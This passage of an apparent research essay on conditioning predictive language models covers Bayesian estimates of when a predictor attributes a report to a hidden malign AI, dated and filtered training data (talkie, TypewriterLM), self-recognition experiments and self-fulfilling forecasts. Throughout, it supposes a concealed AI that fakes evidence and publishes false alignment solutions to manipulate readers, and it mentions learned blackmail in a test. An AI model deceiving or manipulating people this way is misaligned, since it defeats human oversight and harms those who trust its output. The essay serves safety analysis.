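*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) later tested this systematically, giving 72 models one document at a time and asking whether the words, and separately the ideas, came from a human or an AI. GPT-4o, from 2024, was right about the words 55 percent of the time and about the ideas 54 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026, reached 94 and 97 percent. Models now very rarely mistake human writing for AI writing, and Gemini 4 Carbon did so for only one of 9,687 human documents.

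The models' explanations complicate the chess argument because the models took one kind of quality, precise factual and technical detail, as a sign of human ideas. They cited hedged claims as signs of AI wording and spelled-out morals as signs of AI ideas. Desai and colleagues used ordinary documents, such as essays, news, fiction and reviews, so their results do not show how a model would explain work that no human has managed.

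Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, found a cruder link between quality and authorship. They asked ten models which of the ten had written each of 1,000 passages of about 500 words. GPT and Claude models had written 40 percent of the passages but received 97.7 percent of the guesses, and overall accuracy was close to chance. The models' reasoning often associated good writing with these well-known families. No human author was among the options, so the experiment shows only that the models made poor use of quality as a clue when choosing between AI systems.

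### How common AI writing has become

A predictor's guess about authorship also depends on how much text AI systems write. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, studied 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers use for training data. They estimated that about 24 percent of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share had risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found significant signs of AI authorship on 10 percent of English-language pages from July 2026. They counted the pages that one detector flagged, whereas Visokay and colleagues corrected for their detectors' false positives and false negatives.

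Both totals include many pages that are older than today's chatbots. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI authorship on more than a third of pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a date, and Pew Research Center, which published the work, warns that these are not a random subset of the web. The company Graphite puts the AI share of new English-language articles at around half since early 2025, with little further growth, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). AI text can therefore keep accumulating in training data even if its share of new writing has stopped growing.

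The chance that a page was written by AI depends heavily on the site it appears on. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI authorship on about one in ten .com pages and one in a hundred .edu pages. As a made-up example, suppose the quality a user asks for is ten times as common in AI-written pages as in human ones. Conditioning on that quality would raise the AI share from 10 to 53 percent on a .com site, but only from 1 to 9 percent on a university's site. A more demanding request could make AI authorship likely even on the university's site.

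The rest of the prompt has to fit the address. To ask for a decade of alignment research, a user might need to invent press statements and news articles about governments agreeing to cooperate on it. A predictor as perceptive as the best models that Desai and colleagues tested could tell if a chatbot wrote them. It might even be able to tell if a human other than the supposed author did. Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55 percent of about 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference, although nobody had ever published the reviews or their authors' names. False dates may do little to prevent such recognition. When Desai and colleagues changed every year in 190 documents to 2026, three of the strongest models changed at most four of their verdicts on each question.

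### The hidden AI's share

Most AI-written text is not malign, and a mediocre report from a chatbot does the user little harm. The serious danger is that the predictor attributes an extraordinary report to a malign AI that already exists without anyone's knowledge. Such an AI might publish a false solution to alignment so that people who later read it, or a prediction of it, would build something that serves the AI's goals. Hubinger and colleagues accept that many malign AIs would not do this, but the danger requires only that some are willing to and that the predictor has learned this.

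james.lucassen and evhub (2022), in *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, worked out how much an unlikely request favours this explanation (evhub is Hubinger's name on the AI Alignment Forum). They assume that the hidden AI knows what users will ask for and can arrange the world to match, so that the requested observation is certain if the AI exists. Let *m* be the predictor's prior probability that there is such an AI, and *h* the probability that humans would produce the report if there were none. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the AI is behind the report is

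P(AI | report) = *m* / (*m* + (1 − *m*) × *h*)

Suppose, for illustration, that the prior probability of a hidden AI is 1 in 100,000, and that all the evidence for one comes from the user's request. If humans had a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing the report, the AI explanation is one tenth as likely as the human one, so its probability is 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. If humans had a one in a million chance, the AI explanation is ten times as likely as the human one, and its probability is about 91 percent.

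| Chance that humans produce the report | AI's share of one draw | Chance that ten independent draws include the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 61% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 91% | over 99.9% |

The table shows why the risk of a conditional cannot be reduced below a certain level. Once the chance of a human author falls below the prior probability of a hidden AI, the predictor's output is more likely to be the AI's writing than a person's. Careful wording cannot remove this risk, because the AI can fake any observation the user adds. Even conditionals meant to exclude AI from the predicted world, such as the destruction of chip factories, can only make a new AI less likely to appear.

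How close to the floor a user should go depends on the user's alternatives. james.lucassen and evhub say the human chance should never be lower than the odds of a hidden AI multiplied by the odds that the best alternative plan succeeds. That limit is 1 in 100,000 if the alternative has an even chance of working, and 9 in 100,000 if it works nine times out of ten. In the second case, a single draw at the limit carries a 10 percent risk, the same as the risk of the alternative failing. They also say that a request anywhere near the limit would take extraordinary confidence in one's forecasts.

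The calculation includes only humans and a hidden malign AI. That was a natural simplification in 2022, but AI systems now do research openly, so a predictor would give them some probability of writing the report too. Suppose that publicly known AI systems had a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing the report by themselves. With a human chance of 1 in 10,000 and the other figures as before, known systems would account for about 90 percent of the probability, humans for 9 percent and the hidden AI for just under 1 percent. The user is then much less likely to read a hidden AI's work, but also very unlikely to get the prediction of humans that the proposal calls for. The safety of the result depends on the known systems, which is why some conditionals are meant to make the predicted AIs well behaved.

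### Whose probabilities, and what the AI knows

The calculation uses only the predictor's estimates, which may differ from the user's. A user might condition on a scenario they think fairly likely, while the predictor, with a better model of international politics, assigns it almost no probability. The request would then fall below the floor without the user knowing. Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking the model for its probabilities beforehand, at least when the request concerns the future. They expect this to be much harder when the request concerns an imagined version of the present.

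*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) gives a reason to distrust a predictor's answers. Laubrock asked six small open-weight base models, and their post-trained versions, whether humans or AI systems had written a set of German texts. Simple classifiers reading the models' internal states separated the two kinds well, but the models' own answers did not, and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. Laubrock also told the models that either 20 or 80 percent of the texts came from an AI. Going from 20 to 80 percent should change an ideal reasoner's log-odds that a text came from an AI by 2.77. The base models changed theirs by less, and most of the post-trained models by more.

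These models had 4 to 12 billion parameters, and far larger ones do much better at recognising AI text. The gap between internal information and answers still matters for the proposal, because the author implied by a model's continuation of a report may differ from the one the model would name if asked. A predictor that gives too little weight to base rates would also differ from the table, and a user could not easily tell in which direction.

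The other strong assumption is that the hidden AI can foresee the prompt. Suppose humans had a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing the requested observation. If the AI had only a one in ten chance of arranging it, the AI's share would fall from 9 percent to about 1 percent. Adam Jermyn, commenting on the post, proposed writing ten equally useful requests and choosing one at random, so that an AI that could prepare for only one would usually guess wrong.

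Lucassen replied with an example in which four helpful, mutually exclusive events each have a one in eight chance of happening naturally. The user picks one at random and conditions on it. An AI that prepares one of the four will match the choice a quarter of the time, which is twice the natural rate, so conditioning doubles the odds that an AI is present. If the user instead conditions on any one of the four happening, the chance is one half naturally and about one with the AI present, so the odds also double and the random choice gains nothing over the broader request. Jermyn agreed and concluded that a user should make the least specific request that is sufficient. Lucassen wanted a proper proof before giving up on randomising, since more complicated cases might behave differently.

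### Feeding results back and running in parallel

Hard research takes years, and a long prediction leaves time for someone in the predicted world to build a malign AI. Hubinger and colleagues argue that predicting one year of work at a time, and putting each result in the next prompt as if it already existed, makes this problem worse. A year of research is less likely to appear overnight than over a year, and the improbability grows with every round.

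Suppose a solution has two independent parts and humans have a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing each. If the user asks for both parts together, the chance that humans produce them is one in a million, and with the earlier prior the hidden AI's share is 91 percent. If the user asks for the first part and then adds it to the prompt for the second, the human chance is still one in a million at best. But if the user asks for the parts in two separate runs, neither of which mentions the other's result, each run carries a risk of about 1 percent, for a total of about 2 percent. Real people then have to combine the parts.

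Parallel runs are therefore useful when a problem splits into pieces that people can work on without seeing one another's answers, but much research can't be split this way. They also keep each prediction short, which helps. Hubinger and colleagues note that the approach rules out most schemes in which a model breaks a question down, answers the parts and builds on its own answers. A capable model might also recognise earlier output in its prompt. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98 percent of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. The improbability stops growing once the predictor correctly infers that a predictor like itself produced the research, but it may not infer that this predictor was safe.

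If a user repeats a run and each draw has a 9 percent chance of coming from a hidden AI, ten independent draws have about a 61 percent chance of including at least one that does. james.lucassen and evhub point out that the draws may not be independent from the user's point of view. The predictor might be nearly certain that humans wrote all such reports, or nearly certain that an AI did, while the user doesn't know which. If the user gives the second possibility 9 percent, the total risk stays at 9 percent however many reports the user reads. But a hidden AI could conceal its traces and leave the predictor uncertain. The draws would then vary, and the risk would grow with each report.

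Hubinger and colleagues also consider running the predictor several times and keeping the majority answer. If each of eleven independent runs had a 9 percent chance of returning an AI's answer, most of the answers would come from an AI only about 0.02 percent of the time. A person who compared the reports would have to read any that an AI wrote, so the answers must be in a form that a program can compare, such as a choice between two experiments. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a predicted AI's output might still attack the computer that runs the comparison.

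### Whether the method helps only a safe world

Hubinger and colleagues raise an objection to their own proposal. Predicting the future is fairly safe if malign AI systems are unlikely to appear, but then the world was going to be fine anyway. If such systems are likely to appear, the predicted futures contain them, which makes the predictions dangerous. Conditioning would therefore seem to leave the overall risk unchanged.

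The 2022 post contains most of a reply. Let *c* be the chance that a plan succeeds if people simply carry it out, and let *n* be the predictor's probability, before any conditioning, that the predicted world contains no manipulative AI. If the user conditions on the plan's success, the chance of getting a report from honest humans is

*n* × *c* / (*n* × *c* + 1 − *n*)

This is greater than *c* whenever *n* is greater than 1/(2 − *c*). That threshold is about one half for a plan with almost no chance of success and 91 percent for a plan that would work nine times out of ten, in which case carrying out the plan is usually wiser. With the figures from the table, asking the predictor turns a research effort's 1 in 10,000 chance of success into a 91 percent chance of an honest solution. The gain comes from selecting a predicted world in which the researchers were lucky and copying what they wrote.

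Nobody in the predicted world has to implement the solution, either. Even if the researchers there published it too late to save themselves, it would still be useful to the person who asked. But that person receives only text, so a predicted treaty or well-run research institute is useful only for what they can learn from reading about it.

james.lucassen and evhub also consider a world that is running out of time. In their example, people would solve alignment in 35 years on average and build advanced AI in 25, with a standard deviation of 5 years for each. If the two dates are independent, alignment comes first only about 8 percent of the time. Predicted research that saved ten years would raise this to 50 percent, or to about 45 percent after allowing for a 9 percent chance that the research came from a hidden AI.

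This answers the objection for a world that is safe now but on course to become dangerous. The formula assumes that no hidden AI exists in the user's own world, on the grounds that people there would already have lost, and it counts any report from honest humans as a working solution. The method also requires predictions over short periods. If most futures contain a malign AI within ten years, a twenty-year research programme has a low *n* before the user has conditioned on anything. The method therefore works best early, while there is still good evidence that nobody has built such a system. Hubinger and colleagues observe that uncertainty about what other laboratories have built is enough to raise the prior probability of a malign AI, and that uncertainty grows as AI systems improve.

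### Asking for no more than the model can do

A model's abilities limit how well it can write, whichever author it predicts. GPT-3.5 could not have solved alignment, whatever paper title it was given. Asking for a full solution makes the model more likely to predict an AI author, even if it can't produce a solution, so a user who asks for more than the model can do takes on extra risk without any benefit.

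Hubinger and colleagues propose listing conditionals from most to least likely, measuring the quality of the model's work under each, and stopping when the work no longer improves. A user might start with an ordinary researcher's notes, then ask for a good paper by a strong group, and only later try a major breakthrough. They also suggest asking for something more achievable than solving alignment itself, such as advice on how to condition predictors safely. People are more likely to make progress on that, so a human remains a more plausible author than an AI. The predicted researchers might conclude that there is no safe way to condition predictors, which would be better to learn before spending years building them.

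The stopping rule depends on scoring the work. A program can score chess or machine-checked mathematics, but people have to read and judge each alignment report, which exposes them to whatever the predicted author wrote before they know whether they asked for too much. A manipulative report would also be written to score well, so an apparent improvement far down the list could be a sign that the predicted author has changed.

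## Predicting a world without AI

Asking the model for less keeps it plausible that a human wrote the answer, but limits what the user gets. A more ambitious approach is to have the model predict a world with no AI able to write the answer. Hubinger and colleagues discuss three ways to try this: describing an event that stops AI development, moving the prediction into the past, and removing AI-written text from the training data.

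### Disasters that stop AI development

The event could be a natural disaster that destroys the factories that make advanced computer chips, a solar flare, a political crisis that cuts supply chains, or an "AI winter" in which progress stalls. Hubinger and colleagues' most extreme example is a nuclear war that sets civilisation back but leaves enough alignment researchers alive to work for many years while nobody can build a powerful AI. The predictor only has to assign the event a reasonably high probability, whether or not users want it to happen, and Hubinger and colleagues think nuclear war may meet that condition.

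Suppose, as an invented example, that a user gives the predictor news reports of a disaster at the chip factories and asks for a research report published ten years later. The predictor puts the chance that somebody builds a malign AI in those ten years at 30 percent if nothing unusual happens, and at 1 percent after the disaster. Without a malign AI, researchers write such a report 10 percent of the time, while a malign AI always produces one. There is also a 1 in 100,000 chance that a malign AI already exists in secret, and it can fake the news reports too.

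| Predictor's probability for the disaster | Human author | Malign AI built during the decade | Malign AI that already exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disaster in the prompt | 19% | 81% | under 0.01% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 83% | 8% | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 47% | 5% | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 0.1% | 99% |

Conditioning on a fairly likely disaster makes a human author much more probable. Conditioning on a rarer one leaves more of the probability with an existing AI, as the floor on every conditional implies. The result again depends on the predictor's own probabilities. A user who gives the disaster a 1 in 100 chance will expect a human author 90 percent of the time, but if the predictor gives it 1 in 10,000, the actual probability of a human author is 47 percent. That probability would also be only 47 percent after the 1 in 100 disaster if the predictor gave an existing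 AI a 1 in 1,000 chance.

The example also overstates how much research would get done after a disaster, since it assumes that researchers would work as well as before. Survivors of a nuclear war would have fewer colleagues and less equipment, and much alignment research consists of experiments on large models. But losing the chip factories would leave the chips already in data centres and the models running on them. In early 2023, a world that could make no new chips would have had no AI capable of original research, but at the end of 2026 it would still have the systems that exist now, so the user would need a larger and less likely disaster.

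As a safeguard, Hubinger and colleagues suggest also specifying that developers have agreed on a comparatively safe method of building AI. If the predictor still predicts an AI author, that AI is then more likely to be well behaved. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that this could work as the main method, because the user would already need a good idea of how to build a safe AI. It can also backfire, because if the predictor gives a technique almost no chance of working, it may treat an announcement of success as evidence of a mistake or manipulation.

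### Old data and old dates

Moving the prediction into the past lowers the minimum risk of predicting a malign AI. A predictor trained on nothing written after 2015 only has to account for the chance that a malign AI existed in 2015, which was much less likely than it is today. Users could instead ask a modern model about 2015, which would let developers train on all their data. But a model with data up to 2022 has evidence that there was no nuclear war in 2020, while a model whose data ends in 2019 has no evidence against one. Given news reports of the war, the modern model might treat them as a request for an alternative history, but it might also treat them as fiction or as the work of an AI that falsified the record. Hubinger and colleagues consider such requests fairly dangerous unless developers understand which interpretation the model will use.

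There is evidence that telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date only partly works. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 questions from forecasting tournaments and told them to use only what they could have known before January 2023. Every model could have seen the answers to some of the questions in training, while the answers to the rest came too late for any of them. If the instruction had worked, the models would have forecast both groups equally well, but it closed only 48 percent of the gap. It worked best on business questions, where it closed 91 percent, and worst on politics, where it closed 33 percent. Li and colleagues suggest that heavily reported events are harder for models to ignore.

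The later questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues compared two models on questions resolved in the last quarter of 2024, a period included in DeepSeek-V3.2's training data but not in GPT-5.1's. They used the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which is 0 for a perfect forecast and 0.25 for always answering 50 percent. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 0.204, although the two did about equally well on questions whose outcomes were in neither model's training data.

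Models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length showed a larger gap than the others. Yet almost 99 percent of their written reasoning did not mention later events, so a user could not have found the leak by reading it. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) cites similar findings from economics, including a test with false dates that no modern model passed when forecasting the economy.

These experiments used instruction-following assistants and measured their forecasts, not which author a model was predicting. Still, they give little reason to expect that a modern model writing as a 2015 researcher would write without knowledge of later AI systems.

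Hubinger and colleagues describe two kinds of training that might make dates more reliable. Developers could insert tags with each document's date and web address throughout the training text, and users could then set the date in the same format. The tags would be stronger evidence of the date if developers never trained the model on false ones. Developers could also present all documents in chronological order, so that the model always predicts text newer than anything it has trained on. But most of its practice would cover very short intervals, such as predicting the next day's news, and that skill may not carry over to predicting the next decade.

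### talkie, a model of text from before 1931

The best-documented attempt to train a capable model on old text alone is talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model that Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released in April 2026 (*Introducing talkie*). They wanted to study how well models forecast, whether a model can arrive at inventions made after its data ends, and which features of language models come from the modern web. Although they did not build talkie as a safety measure, its training data meets the proposal's requirement for old data, because no AI system could have written any text from before 1931.

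The training data contains 260 billion tokens from English-language books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court rulings. Levine and colleagues stopped at the end of 1930 because American copyright has expired on works up to that date. For comparison, they trained a second model on modern web pages, using the same design and amount of computation.

On average, talkie did worse than its twin on standard tests, though the two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic. About half of the gap disappeared when Levine and colleagues removed questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930. They suspect that the rest comes from poor transcription and differences in subject matter.

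They also tested whether models of this kind could learn to program in Python from a few examples, giving them 100 attempts at each problem. The old-text models solved far fewer problems than modern ones, though larger models did better. All their correct answers were either one-line programs or small changes to an example. Once, talkie received a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

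To measure talkie's predictions about the future, Levine and colleagues recorded the probability it assigned to the wording of nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. It assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, after which the probabilities levelled off. Its explicit forecasts are poor. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that it described a 2026 in which steamships connect London and New York in ten days, which would have been slow even in 1930. Duvenaud, quoted in Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data*, said that such models did not yet seem smart enough to work out when their data ends. A stronger predictor might be able to, and its predictions would then depend on what it concluded about its camera.

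### How later text gets in

Levine and colleagues filtered the documents with a program that looks for word sequences out of place in the period, but some later material got through. An earlier, smaller version of talkie named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed his New Deal laws. The released model can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Old books are hard to date. The Decoder explains that the 1960 edition of a 1925 book may have a new preface, and that library catalogues sometimes give the wrong year.

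*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) independently tested talkie by asking it about 1,025 events after 1930. The chat version gave some correct detail beyond the wording of the question for 0.9 percent of them, and the base model for 0.3 percent. However, a model can reveal only what it can recall, and on events from before the cutoff, the chat version managed 53.3 percent and the base model only 8.8 percent. A more capable model trained on the same documents would probably reveal more of the post-1930 information that slipped into them.

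Luo and colleagues also trained their own model, TypewriterLM, with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of text dated 1700 to 1913. It still generated text stating that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918. They traced this to a series of reports on American mineral resources, which the library had catalogued under 1882, the year the series began. An early version even contained information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably from a journal of the House of Representatives that started in 1789.

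Transcription can also add later text to the data, in this case text written by an AI. Software had to convert every page of talkie's data from a scan. In controlled experiments, a model trained on text from conventional transcription software learned only 30 percent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70 percent. Newer AI transcribers make fewer mistakes, but Levine and colleagues found that they tend to insert modern facts. The team is therefore developing its own transcription system for historical text.

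### Modern models in post-training

AI has had more influence on talkie's chat version than on its base model. Levine and colleagues began post-training with questions and answers drawn from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judge talkie's answers to varied new requests, and trained talkie towards the answers that Claude judged better. Talkie's average score for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained talkie on selected conversations it had with Claude Opus 4.6.

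Levine and colleagues acknowledge that AI feedback inevitably makes talkie's behaviour less true to its period. After this stage, the smaller version of talkie wrote in the numbered lists typical of modern websites. The chat version therefore combines predictions of people from before 1931 with the behaviour Claude rewarded. A user who wanted predictions of only human authors would need the base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow requests. Levine and colleagues hope that later versions can use models trained on old text as judges.

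Luo and colleagues tried to keep modern influence out of TypewriterLM's post-training. Each answer in their examples could use only words from a passage written before 1913, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "this", and a program rejected answers that broke this rule. A version trained on about a thousand of these examples won 46.5 percent of comparisons on 376 prompts against GPT-1900, a smaller model of old text that was further trained on answers that a modern AI wrote freely. But Claude Opus wrote the questions for the thousand examples, and an AI judge chose which answers to keep.

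Other developers screen modern examples instead. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes using a small OpenAI model to filter out examples that mention real people, events or dates. This removes facts from after the cutoff, but an AI-written arithmetic exercise would pass the screen.

### Other models with a cutoff date

Several research groups have trained dated models, mostly for history or finance. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents models of Polish text from before 1918, surveys many of them. Ranke-4B is a family of 4-billion-parameter models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. TiMaGPT has twelve small models with cutoffs between 2011 and 2022, and ChronoGPT has one for each year from 1999 to 2024. Financial researchers want these models because a model trained on text about a market crash can't fairly test whether anyone could have predicted it.

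Luo and colleagues compared how well base models answer school science questions and choose the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Latest text | Parameters | Easier science | Harder science | Everyday scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 36.7 | 23.9 | 32.3 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3 | 27.9 | 36.1 |
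| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8 | 35.6 | 49.8 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 billion | 50.8 | 28.2 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4 | 51.6 | 65.9 |

On everyday scenes, talkie performs about as well as GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with about an eighth as many parameters. Modern wording explains part of the difference between old and new models. When Luo and colleagues rewrote timeless scenes in older prose, talkie scored 52.3 percent and Qwen3-4B scored 54.0 percent. But the gap narrowed mainly because Qwen3-4B did worse on old prose, so the result does not show that talkie has hidden abilities.

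### Removing AI-written text

Filtering AI writing out of modern data would keep recent human knowledge, and it might teach the model to predict a data source that never includes AI writing. Researchers have also tested removing writing about AI, but that work concerns how a model behaves when it does predict an AI.

The filter would have to be almost perfect, since even a few missed pages would teach the model that AI exists, and the best detectors still miss too much. When Desai and colleagues tested whether Claude Fable 5.2 could tell if a human or an AI had worded a document, it was wrong about 6 percent of the documents. Because false alarms are so rare, nearly all of those errors were probably AI texts that it took for human ones, so it probably missed at least 6 percent of the AI texts. If 24 percent of web pages contain AI text, as Visokay and colleagues estimated, a filter with a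 6 percent miss rate would let through about 14 million such pages for every billion pages it checked. They would make up nearly 2 percent of the pages left after filtering.

Wrongly discarding human writing is a much smaller problem. A filter with Gemini 4 Carbon's false-alarm rate would discard only about 78,000 of the 760 million human pages, so developers could use a stricter filter that discards every doubtful page. However, running one of the strongest models over an entire training set would be expensive, and cheaper detectors may miss more AI writing.

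Even if a filter removed all AI writing from the training data, the model might not learn that AI writing never appears there. It could instead learn that only pages the filter accepts appear there, which fits the data equally well. A model that learned this could still predict an AI author whose style would get past the filter. Hubinger and colleagues raise a similar worry about deleting information that contradicts a conditional, since the model may start predicting the deletion process.

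Experiments on post-training data give a practical reason for caution. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied unwanted habits that models pick up from examples written by another model, such as confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed the habit, but deleting the prompts and answers did not. The model could evidently learn the habit from the remaining examples too, and Engels and Nanda could not say exactly which features of the data carried it. They studied post-training, not a base model's idea of its camera, but their results show that one can infer little from the absence of the obvious examples.

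The third difficulty is that people pass on what AI systems tell them. Someone may repeat a chatbot's explanation in their own words, or write up a proof that an AI found. Text written by a human can therefore contain an AI's ideas. A malign AI could also steer people deliberately. Detectors may help with ordinary cases, since the strongest models recognise AI ideas at least as well as AI wording. But detectors offer less protection against a system that is trying to hide its influence, and they can't be applied to conversations that nobody recorded.

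### The cost in data and ability

Describing a disaster removes nothing from the training data, so the predictor keeps all its knowledge and skill. But the predicted work is worse because the researchers in that world have worse conditions, and the disaster makes the requested scenario less probable.

Filtering would remove about a quarter of today's web pages, and a larger share of recent ones. It would also remove some of the most valuable documents, such as the AI-assisted proofs of 2026. A predictor trained without those proofs would have to predict mathematicians who did not know them.

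Old text is scarce, and nobody can produce more. Levine and colleagues estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough to train a model about as capable as the first ChatGPT. But more text from before 1931 would not cover digital computers or neural networks, so a user who wanted help with AI alignment would have to explain both in the prompt. A predictor trained only on that text might reasonably treat the explanation as fiction.

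A cutoff shortly before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would lose much less. It would keep most of the history of computing and several years of alignment research, while excluding nearly all chatbot writing. GPT-3.5 shows that text from before that date is enough to train at least a moderately capable model. Developers can also date this text more easily by using archived copies of the web, since a copy saved in 2021 cannot contain a sentence written in 2023, whatever date appears on the page. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) describes ChronoGPT's training data as a mixture of such web snapshots, archived news and scientific literature.

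The existing yearly models are small, however. Luo and colleagues report that the largest has 4 billion parameters and that the training data for each yearly cutoff is about 100 billion tokens. Larger models would still help only with predictions close to the cutoff. If a user asked a very good predictor with data up to 2021 for a research report from 2026, its prediction would have to account for how AI systems might have developed by then.

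## A predictor that predicts itself or doubts its data

A prediction about a world that contains AI may have to include the predictor itself. The predictor's prompt can contain its own output, and people can change what happens by acting on its forecasts. A predictor that covers enough explanations for its data may also assign some probability to the data being a simulation produced by an AI system.

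### Continuing its own text

A language model adds each token it writes to the text it is continuing, so after a few pages most of that text may be its own. Hubinger and colleagues point out that if the model infers this, its task becomes predicting what it will itself write next. The model will write whatever it predicts, so any prediction is correct, whether or not a human author would have written the same thing.

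A perfect imitation of a real document would contain no clue to its origin, but a model may be better at spotting its own text than at writing text that passes as real. Hubinger and colleagues expect this to usually be the case, because many things are easier to check than to produce. Their example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. Suppose a model is continuing a page on which a mathematician lists the two factors. If the model cannot find them, it has to write digits that merely look right. A computer can multiply the two numbers in a fraction of a second and show that they are wrong. A real mathematician would be very unlikely to publish wrong factors, so the mistake is evidence that a program wrote the page.

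A model can also treat its conditional as a prompt rather than as real data. If a user supplies very unlikely news reports, the best explanation may be that somebody invented them to get a prediction out of a model, and the most likely continuation is then more of the prompt. Developers could have a second model reject any input it classifies as artificial, but this works only if the second model detects such inputs as well as the first does. Hubinger and colleagues are more hopeful about a model that identifies where its input came from and still predicts what would follow if the input were genuine. They are unsure whether training would produce this behaviour, but they expect developers to work on it for commercial reasons, since a model that only extends prompts or predicts its own output is of little use.

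The pretraining penalty indicates what kind of self-prediction would score best. If a model draws its next token from the same probabilities *q* that it predicts, its expected penalty is

−Σ *q*(*x*) × ln *q*(*x*)

This quantity is the entropy of the prediction. It is 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely and 0 when one token is certain. A model that chose its text to keep the penalty low would therefore write very predictable text. A strict predictor would not choose its text for that purpose, but researchers can measure the entropy.

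### Experiments on self-recognition

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, used entropy, a measure of a model's uncertainty, to test whether models respond differently to their own writing. For a post-trained Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the median entropy was 0.02 on its own chat replies and 1.74 on ordinary web pages. Because web pages differ from chat replies in many ways, Asvin G. and Lindsey also had five post-trained models answer the same 20 prompts, then measured each model's entropy on all the answers. Every model had the lowest entropy on its own answers.

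The effect comes from post-training. Asvin G. and Lindsey compared the versions of OLMo-3, a 32-billion-parameter model, that its developers released at each stage of training. The base model was no more certain about its own text than about other models' text. After fine-tuning on example conversations, the model was more certain about its own text, but only when that text was in the position of an assistant's reply. Training on preferences between pairs of answers extended this difference to text in any position, and reinforcement learning made it larger. The difference also grew with model size, from almost nothing in post-trained models with about 2 billion parameters to between 0.1 and 0.4 in those with about 70 billion.

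A model does not need any idea of itself to behave this way. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that post-trained models internally track how unlikely the latest token was under their earlier predictions, and that changing this signal changes the entropy of their next prediction. Text that keeps matching a model's predictions is enough to make it more certain. Even a base model became steadily more certain over a long passage when the researchers made it favour its most likely tokens, but its entropy stayed roughly level with ordinary sampling. This is a reason to sample from a base model's unaltered probabilities if it is meant to keep predicting a human author.

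Models have done worse when researchers simply asked them whether they wrote a text. Bai and colleagues also asked their ten models this, after each had written a tenth of the passages. Always answering "no" would have been right 90 percent of the time, but the models averaged 82.1 percent on passages of about 100 words and 72.3 percent on passages of about 500. Some almost always said no, and GPT-5 reasoned that it should not claim a text without being certain. Other results are mixed. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes an experiment in which a small chat model recognised its own writing while its base model did poorly. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites another in which models simply picked whichever answer they rated best.

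A model's denial is weak evidence about what its predictions take into account. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that models can report when somebody else has written the opening of their reply, but through a different mechanism from the one that lowers entropy. Post-trained models also largely settle on a reply's topic before they write its first word, and entropy rose when the researchers supplied an opening on a different topic. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* suggests that models may recognise their own output by comparing it with such earlier intentions.

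These findings are mostly encouraging for the proposal to predict humans, which is best suited to base models. However, the experiments measured certainty and recognition, and did not test whether a model that recognises its own text stops predicting the human author it started with, the failure Hubinger and colleagues worry about.

### A forecast that causes a bank run

A predictor that never reads its own output may still have to predict that output's effects if other people read it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) surveys research on performative predictions, which can change the outcomes they are about. Some of these are self-fulfilling, meaning they come true because somebody made them.

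Suppose a trusted AI system announces the chance of a bank run, in which so many customers withdraw their money that the bank cannot pay. If the announced chance is low, most customers stay calm and the true chance is 10 percent. If it is high, they rush to withdraw and the true chance is 99 percent. The system can correctly announce either 10 or 99 percent. These are called fixed points because announcing either probability makes it the true one.

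The two correct forecasts get different scores. If the true chance is *p* and the system announces *p*, the expected squared error is *p* × (1 − *p*), which is 0.09 for the calm bank and about 0.01 for the failing one. The penalty used to train language models is also lower for the run, at 0.06 against 0.33. A forecaster that chose the announcement with the best expected score would accurately forecast a run that its own announcement caused.

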